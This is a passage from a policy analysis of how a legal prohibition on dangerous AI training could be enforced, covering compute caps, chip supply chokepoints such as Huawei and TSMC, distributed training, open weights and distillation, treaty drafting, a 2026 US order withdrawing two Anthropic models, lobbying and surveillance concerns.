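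The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Half of Huawei's chips this year probably use slower memory. Most of the rest depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and the Chinese-made supply is enough for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling ten times China's usable domestic supply in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11 percent. As memory becomes less scarce, chip speed will increasingly limit Huawei, because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own before 2030.

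Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's, which leaves it far behind commercially but is plenty for someone who wants to break a prohibition. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents would make about 75 clusters of 11,600. Even 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output would make about 20. Huawei's less mature software would reduce these numbers somewhat, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

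China already has a suitable site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses only Huawei chips and has the computing power of an estimated 81,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in the projection, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. However, some of its components came from outside China. Epoch AI thinks the site uses two older Huawei models, and analysts who took one of these apart found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

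Controlling the foreign suppliers can therefore keep China well behind the United States in total computing power for several more years. But a prohibition needs China's agreement to stop the Chinese government, or a company it supports, from carrying out a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

### Training spread over many sites

A limit on the size of a cluster is easier to enforce if developers have to keep their chips together. They have usually done so because chips training the same model must exchange results constantly. A model with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes in a common format, and sending it over an ordinary one-gigabit internet connection takes about 160 seconds. If several sites had to do this after every training step, which may take only a few seconds, their chips would be idle nearly all the time.

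Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before it combines its results with the others'. If the sites exchange results once an hour, a wait of 160 seconds takes up less than 5 percent of their time. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-weight model in roughly this way, with machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, on the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each unit of text. A run of that size would need approval under the draft treaty but is far below the treaty's cap.

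The method gets harder to use as models grow. A model with a trillion weights would take more than four hours to send over the same connection. The sites would need faster lines, better compression or longer periods of training separately between exchanges, and those longer periods can make training less efficient.

For a prohibition, the number of participants matters as much as the technology. Eight people with 15 H100s each could complete 10²⁴ operations in about 97 days if the distance between them didn't slow the training. If it halved their speed, they would need 16 people to finish in the same time. Each would own fewer chips than the treaty allows outside monitored facilities. The joint run would still need approval, but inspectors would have no large building to look for. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take more than 770 such owners, and a conspiracy of that size would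 probably not stay secret. Distributed training therefore threatens low compute caps before high ones.

### Models that someone else has trained

Open weights let people skip the training run if they wait a short time. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

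Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. The best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to an October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

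All of these estimates of the gap may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Part of that difference may arise because some companies that host open models for testers run them badly.

Many of these models also need little hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so their real lag may be somewhat longer. Running a model on such a chip is much easier than training one. People who downloaded a model that S. 5493 forbids might therefore be able to use it at home.

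Running a capable model at scale is also becoming cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study that found drops of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another. A group with stolen or published weights can therefore do more with the same budget each year, though there is no single reliable rate.

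Waiting for better algorithms takes longer than these delays of months. At the threefold rate, it would be six years before 16 H100s could do the work of 11,600. But once a model's weights are published, anyone can have the finished model in an afternoon. The British institute, AISI, considers the gap between closed and open models useful preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses first. It says that after a dangerous model is released, the risk of misuse is "persistent and irreversible".

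An input rule can still help, because somebody has to do the large training run before there are any weights to publish. If a compute cap stopped every developer from training more capable models, no new open ones would appear either. The cap would not affect copies already in circulation, and one developer outside the agreement could undo it by training a more capable model and releasing the weights. A drafter who relies on a cap should therefore also restrict the release of weights from models trained before the cap or under an exemption.

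Distillation is harder to stop because any paying customer can collect a strong model's answers, even if the original developer publishes nothing. Suppose a customer collects 10 billion *tokens* (word fragments) of answers and uses them to train an open model with 10 billion weights. The training takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, far below even the treaty's approval threshold. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $100,000.

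Such a student model may acquire the one ability the law is meant to restrict, even if it doesn't match its teacher in everything else. The law can count the training of the original open model and the generation of the answers towards the total, but it would be difficult to prove where a set of answers came from. The company that sells access to the stronger model is better placed to intervene, since it can limit or investigate customers who collect answers in bulk. If the stronger model is also open, no company controls access to it.

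Distillation also makes algorithmic progress harder to measure. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the compute used in the final training run is a poor measure of what it took to produce such a model. The sixfold rate therefore omits one of the cheaper ways to catch up.

### More access and better performance

Pilz and colleagues name two effects of better efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, which benefits the biggest spenders as well.

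One illustration compares a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large developer can afford a new capability first, then the company and finally the individual. By then, the large developer has more advanced capabilities. In practice, large developers have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens their lead.

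For a ban on a fixed capability, the access effect matters most. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to build the forbidden system today, many more people will be able to build it in four years, and the leading laboratories' ability to build something far more powerful by then will not change that. The number of actors able to build the forbidden system can only grow unless research stops or some other ingredient stays scarce.

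A threshold that moves with the frontier depends more on the performance effect. Because the leaders keep pulling ahead, the threshold continues to cover only a small group of them, including whoever is likely to discover a new danger first. This is useful for a duty to test models or report incidents. But a capability that only the leaders had last year soon falls below the threshold, and any number of smaller developers can then reproduce it without having to tell anyone.

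A cap fixed at a number of operations is vulnerable to both effects. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise the capability of leading models by about 0.3 points a year if training compute stayed constant, compared with 0.55 points for the actual frontier. Developers who stayed at the cap could thus match the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, about 0.55 points, roughly every 22 months. To keep capability constant, legislators would have to halve the cap every seven or eight months at the threefold rate, or about every four and a half months at the sixfold rate. Few legislatures could keep up, so a drafter would need to let an agency set the cap or write a schedule of reductions into the law.

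Pilz and colleagues also consider what happens when leaders reach a *performance ceiling*, a level beyond which further improvement is impossible or useless. Efficiency gains then help only the followers, who catch up. A prohibition creates such a ceiling for everyone who obeys it, while violators can keep approaching the ceiling and eventually pass it.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to protect people from weaker ones, for example by finding flaws in software before attackers do. Under a prohibition, nobody could lawfully train those stronger models. Losing this defence would matter less where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt, for instance, that even a very good protein model could easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one.

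### The closure of two drug suppliers

The American drug trade offers evidence of what can happen when a government closes a chokepoint. In mid-1995 federal authorities shut down two suppliers of precursors, the chemicals illegal laboratories use to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35 percent, and use among people under arrest by 55 percent. The paper found no evidence of a substantial reduction in property or violent crime.

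Most of this did not last. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and treatment admissions took longer, but were close to their earlier levels within 18 months.

Other precursor controls have had mixed results. American states later restricted sales of cold medicines that contain a precursor. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that these laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent, but find no evidence that people consumed less of the drug. The closure of a chemical company in Mexico in March 2007 was followed by a longer decline. The number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by about 35 percent and generally stayed below its earlier level through 2014, according to a study reported by R&D World. Other causes may have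 contributed over so long a period.

Recovery would probably be slower for chips than it was after 1995. A new chemical distributor can enter the market quickly, but nobody can replace ASML or TSMC within 18 months. Huawei has had government support and years to prepare, but it still depends on foreign parts.

A chip control is weaker at first than a precursor control because AI chips last for several years. Laboratories use up their precursors and must keep buying more, so a closure hurts them almost at once. If every factory stopped making AI chips tomorrow, more than 15 million H100-equivalents would remain, and a developer who already had enough for a forbidden run could ignore the closure.

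Substitution does carry over from drugs to chips. Drug dealers stretched a scarce product by diluting it, and Huawei similarly replaces scarce high-bandwidth memory with a slower kind. Developers short of chips can turn to better algorithms, distillation or someone else's open weights, and chip controls give them more reason to do so.

The state laws on cold medicines closed many small laboratories without reducing methamphetamine use, presumably because larger producers elsewhere made up the difference. An AI authority could likewise close hundreds of small clusters without making a forbidden training run any less likely, so the number of closures would be a poor measure of success. Prices can also mislead. Four months after the closures of 1995, a gram of methamphetamine cost the same as before but was still less pure. A regulator who tracks the rental price of AI chips should also check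 how much computing a dollar buys.

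## Combining a general ban with duties on a few suppliers

Any chokepoint may not last as long as the prohibition that depends on it, so a drafter can separate the offence from the duties. The offence applies to everyone and can stay the same for decades. The duties apply only to the suppliers and large developers that a violator cannot avoid today, and a regulator can move them to other companies without a new law.

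### Writing the offence

The offence should cover building the dangerous system by any method, so that a better algorithm doesn't create a loophole. But it is hard to prove what an unfinished system was meant to become. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is related to the draft by Scher and colleagues on the website If Anyone Builds It, would have the parties presume that anyone who exceeds the treaty's compute limits without permission was aiming for superintelligence.

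A presumption of intent may work between governments. An American prosecutor, however, has to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and a court would probably reject a presumption that settled the question in advance. A national law can get most of the same effect by making an oversized training run a separate, lesser offence. For that offence, prosecutors would need to prove only that the defendant knew the size of the run. The longest sentences would apply to people who knowingly build the forbidden system.

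### Who carries the first duty

Chip designers are the best place to start. If the eight or so principal designers outside China register each chip and its first buyer, authorities can use that list in every later check. Owners of large clusters come next, because they know where the chips are now. Their duty could begin at about 10,000 H100s, since authorities can probably find clusters of that size without the owner's help, and extend to smaller clusters as detection improves. Cloud companies would identify customers who rent more than several hundred chips.

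Developers should also notify officials of large training runs, although a violator would not file an honest notice. The notices are useful mainly because officials can compare them with reports from chip designers and cloud companies.

A regulator has good reason to look more closely when those records don't match, when a cluster draws far more power than its declared work needs, or when an employee makes a credible report. None of these proves a violation, so the regulator should ask questions or inspect before imposing any penalty. A law should also use both training compute and capability tests as triggers, since a compute trigger at 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

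A review also needs a default for when the regulator is late. Under the annotated draft, a developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must submit its training code in advance, and the run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes. Approval by default protects small developers from a slow agency, but it also lets a risky run through when the agency has too few staff. For the few dozen developers above 10²⁵ operations, a drafter could reasonably require the agency's explicit approval before a run starts.

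### Who may move a threshold

Legislatures are too slow to update a compute threshold as algorithms improve. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, so another body has to be able to change the threshold.

The annotated draft gives this power to the head of its proposed agency, who can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless a majority of the agency's executive council approves it. The speed is right, but "a security risk" is a loose standard for a change that can make someone's business illegal. A national law could require a specific finding, such as a test result or a failed audit, and make the regulator publish it with any dangerous details removed. It could also let one official lower a threshold in an emergency but require a full board to raise it, because companies will mostly press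 for higher thresholds.

### Chips that people already own

Rules for new chips do not cover the 15 million or more H100-equivalents already in use. The annotated draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it to a monitored facility. It also forbids owners from splitting clusters to avoid this rule. A 100-day training run could be completed in that time, so the ban on training has to start on the first day.

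Five American companies own about 71 percent of the stock of AI chips, and a regulator can begin by writing to them. Buying everyone else's chips would cost about $136 billion at 2025 prices. It makes more sense to let owners keep chips they register, offer an amnesty for smuggled ones and pay only for those they surrender. Paying for even 50,000 surrendered chips would cost about $1.6 billion, roughly 13 times the Bureau of Industry and Security's yearly enforcement budget.

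### Signs that the point of control should move

A regulator who waits for a violation before shifting duties to other suppliers will act too late. The signs below can show earlier that the suppliers currently under those duties no longer cover the main routes to prohibited AI.

| Sign | What to measure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers outside the rules are growing | Number of forbidden runs that a year of their output could support | Add duties for data-centre owners and clouds; seek an agreement with the makers' government |
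| Registered chips are missing | Missing chips found by random audits, as a number of forbidden runs | Add duties for resellers and smaller owners |
| A covered capability appears below the threshold, in a run large enough to detect | Training compute of the smallest model that has it | Lower the threshold |
| The capability appears in a run too small to detect | The same | Rely more on the general offence; add duties for those who publish or host weights |
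| Users are moving to models from developers outside the rules | Share of traffic on hosting platforms | Add duties for hosting companies |
| Models just above the threshold repeatedly lack the capability | Two years of careful test results | Raise the threshold |

Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, but that is already enough for dozens of forbidden training runs. If regulators acted only once a chip maker reached 10 percent, they would act far too late. Lowering the compute threshold would not help, because regulators would still have no control over Huawei's chips.

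When testers find a capability in a model trained below the threshold, the new threshold should allow for progress until the next review. Suppose the model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations and the next review is a year away. If a year's progress cuts the computation needed by a factor of three to six, the new threshold should be between about 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Runs of those sizes need roughly 1,500 and 770 H100s over 100 days. If the authority can detect only clusters of 10,000 or more, the lower threshold will mostly burden people who would have obeyed anyway, and the authority will have to rely more on the general offence.

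In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. By 2026 their share was about 61 percent among the top models, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. The increase shows that many people can now choose a model whose developer an American rule might not reach. The article treats it as evidence that chip controls failed and may even have sped up China's progress, but the increase doesn't establish that. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and many of them probably shop on price, so its traffic is a poor measure of which models are most capable.

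Some thresholds could rise automatically as chipmakers outside the rules improve. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of the chips America exports to the quality of the chips China makes. This is sensible for a country trying to keep a fixed lead, since refusing to sell what the buyer can get at home achieves little. It would suit a prohibition poorly, because the chips that could be sold legally would improve whenever the illegal alternative did.

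### Aguirre's compute caps and liability

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, combined a fixed limit with a rule about capability in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its central chapter, *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025), proposed that governments cap the computing behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations and a system's speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. The speed cap, equal to about 101,000 H100s at full speed, covers inference, which a limit on training alone misses. Companies would have to report models above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ operations per second.

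To help enforce the caps, chips could block connections to chips that are not on an approved list, or stop after a set amount of work until a "governor" renewed their permission. Aguirre argues that current chips have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic about controls that could withstand a cheating government.

Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* count computing unusually broadly, starting from every computation whose result could change a model's output. Read literally, that includes the training of a stronger model whose answers a developer used for distillation. The definition closes a gap in principle, though distillation would still be hard to prove.

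Below the caps, anyone who creates or hosts a system that is highly capable, general and autonomous would be strictly liable for the harm it does, so a victim would not need to prove fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or by guaranteeing its safety. Courts could halt dangerous work before harm occurred, and executives could be personally liable.

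He says the caps would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. The reporting duty would cover more actors, perhaps 19 to 43 developers worldwide at the end of 2026, based on the model forecasts, plus operators of systems using about 1,000 H100s. Anyone could be liable, including a small firm that gave an open model dangerous tools.

The proposal's main training cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, is too high. It was above every known training run when Aguirre wrote, and by the end of 2026 it would probably stop only the few largest. Liability would then have to deter most dangerous work, but no company can pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Aguirre accepts that liability cannot prevent large-scale risks by itself, so he would add licences that get stricter as systems become more capable. A drafter who adopts his design should start with a lower cap or have the licensing system ready on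 the first day.

### Goldstein and Salib's bargain with China

A domestic law doesn't cover Chinese developers. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and use the threat to get a deal under which both countries slow down.

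The threat and the deal would regulate different actors. If throttling works by limiting computing power, the duties fall on chip exporters, cloud companies and foreign data centres with Chinese customers, all of which already deal with export controls. Chinese developers would be affected but would have no duties under American law. A deal would bind the two governments, and each would have to restrain its own leading laboratories. Developers in other countries could continue unless they needed American or Chinese chips.

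But China can retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's rare earths, has already restricted their export, and has rerouted much of its trade around American tariffs. Chips are harder to reroute than most goods, but smugglers have done it on a large scale. The American threat will also be weaker by 2030 as Huawei improves. And if Washington relaxed its chip controls as part of a deal, more chips would end up in places where outsiders could learn how they were used only with China's cooperation. Any such deal should put inspections in place before the controls are lifted.

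The two governments are still far from this. Before their leaders met in September 2026, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but cooperation on the worst risks was possible. The meeting produced a new channel for discussing AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December) describes American policy as undecided between making technology deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and predicts something in between.

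### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The American government has shown that it can act quickly against a single developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national used its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

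The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company immediately and without public comment. Officials had already used such letters to block chip sales. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members had doubts too.

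The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. About two weeks later, according to Tech Policy Press, the department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days.

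The order placed a duty on one company, and every user in the world lost access to the product. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the same capability was still on sale elsewhere. The order worked so fast because the weights had stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. If people had already downloaded the model, the order could not have recalled their copies.

Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In August, officials completed a voluntary testing programme for closed American models with leading hacking abilities. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the programme exempts open-weight models from American companies and will mostly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No company is therefore legally bound, though about three are in practice, and the models that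 are hardest to withdraw are not reviewed.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner calls the result a licensing system in all but name. The more conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. In a CNBC report reproduced as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because the government has not published the framework. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that even the list of models it covers is unclear.

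A prohibition needs some power to stop a model within hours, and a drafter could keep that power from the June order. But the statute should name the test a model must fail before it can be stopped, and apply that test to every developer with a comparable model. An order should expire unless the regulator defends it in court. Conner would also require disclosure and perhaps let Congress overturn a restriction. If the evidence comes from a supplier, the regulator should disclose the supplier's interests. Amazon, for example, both invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

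### Market power and lobbying

Critics of rules on a few firms worry that the rules will protect those firms. A cap gives the firms an advantage that drafters may overlook, separate from the compliance costs that Sacks raised. If existing models stay legal and nobody may train a better one, their owners hold something that no newcomer can lawfully build. Drafters could make owners sell access on equal terms, or tax the extra profit. Exempting small companies from paperwork also helps, but it doesn't reduce the advantage of owning an old model.

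Chokepoint firms also have strong reasons to lobby. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded President Trump to drop a ban on chip sales to China, according to Phenomenal World (2025). An opinion article in The Washington Times describes American AI companies lobbying to keep chips away from Chinese competitors. The government then gained a financial interest in exports when it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for a 15 percent cut of the sales. A Lawfare podcast debated whether that deal was legal. The government can also influence the firms. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, recounts that when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in November 2026, it said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government".

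A general offence limits what lobbying can achieve, since a company that wins an exemption from reporting still cannot legally build the forbidden system. The statute can also bar the government from taking a share of the sales it regulates. Suppliers would still have influence under both measures, because a regulator that depends on eight chip designers for information will find it hard to offend them.

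### State power and surveillance

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports building the ability to slow AI down. But in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he worries that international restraint could concentrate power and centralise AI development, especially if an institution also decides when progress may resume. Power could also become concentrated within one country, such as the United States. Conner points out that under a secret system, a president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that the November 2026 chip rule also leaves the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards.

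The best reply is to divide the power. One body can set the threshold, another can inspect, and a court can decide whether an order stands. Aguirre suggests a similar arrangement for chips that need permission to run, in which several governors would hold keys and a minimum number of them would have to agree. This protects against one official acting alone, though not against a government that controls all the keyholders.

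The case against surveillance is much stronger when thresholds are low. Aguirre would limit routine oversight to measuring how much computing a cluster does, with no access to data or models. That is plausible for a few dozen companies. Under the annotated draft, inspectors could examine the code and data of anyone planning a run above 10²² operations, a size that a hobbyist with a few chips can reach. A general ban with high thresholds avoids routine inspection, but investigators must follow tips about people who have filed nothing. Requiring a warrant for those searches would protect privacy but let some violators escape.

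In the United States, controls on publishing model weights could also be challenged on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. A drafter who expects to restrict open weights should include these protections from the start, because a court could otherwise strike down the restriction when the regulator needs it.

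### Countries without a chokepoint firm

Most countries make no lithography machines, advanced chips or leading models, so other countries decide what their companies can buy. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better. It also advised using chips as leverage over countries that have not sided with the United States or China. That advice may have been good for Washington, but it gave those countries no say. The June order had the same defect, since it cut off foreign users whose governments had no part in the decision.

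A treaty can give less powerful countries more say. The annotated draft has a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. Most decisions need a simple majority and nobody has a veto, so the ten could outvote the five. The great powers might refuse to join for that reason. The draft also denies AI chips to countries that stay out, so in practice a small country would have to join.

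Some of these countries have more influence than you would expect from their role in the supply chain. Malaysia makes no leading AI chips, but it hosts data centres that use them, and foreign inspectors cannot enter without its consent. Host countries could ask for guaranteed computing time, or a vote on thresholds, in return for admitting inspectors. A country with neither chip factories nor data centres has little to bargain with, and would depend on the treaty's elected seats for influence.
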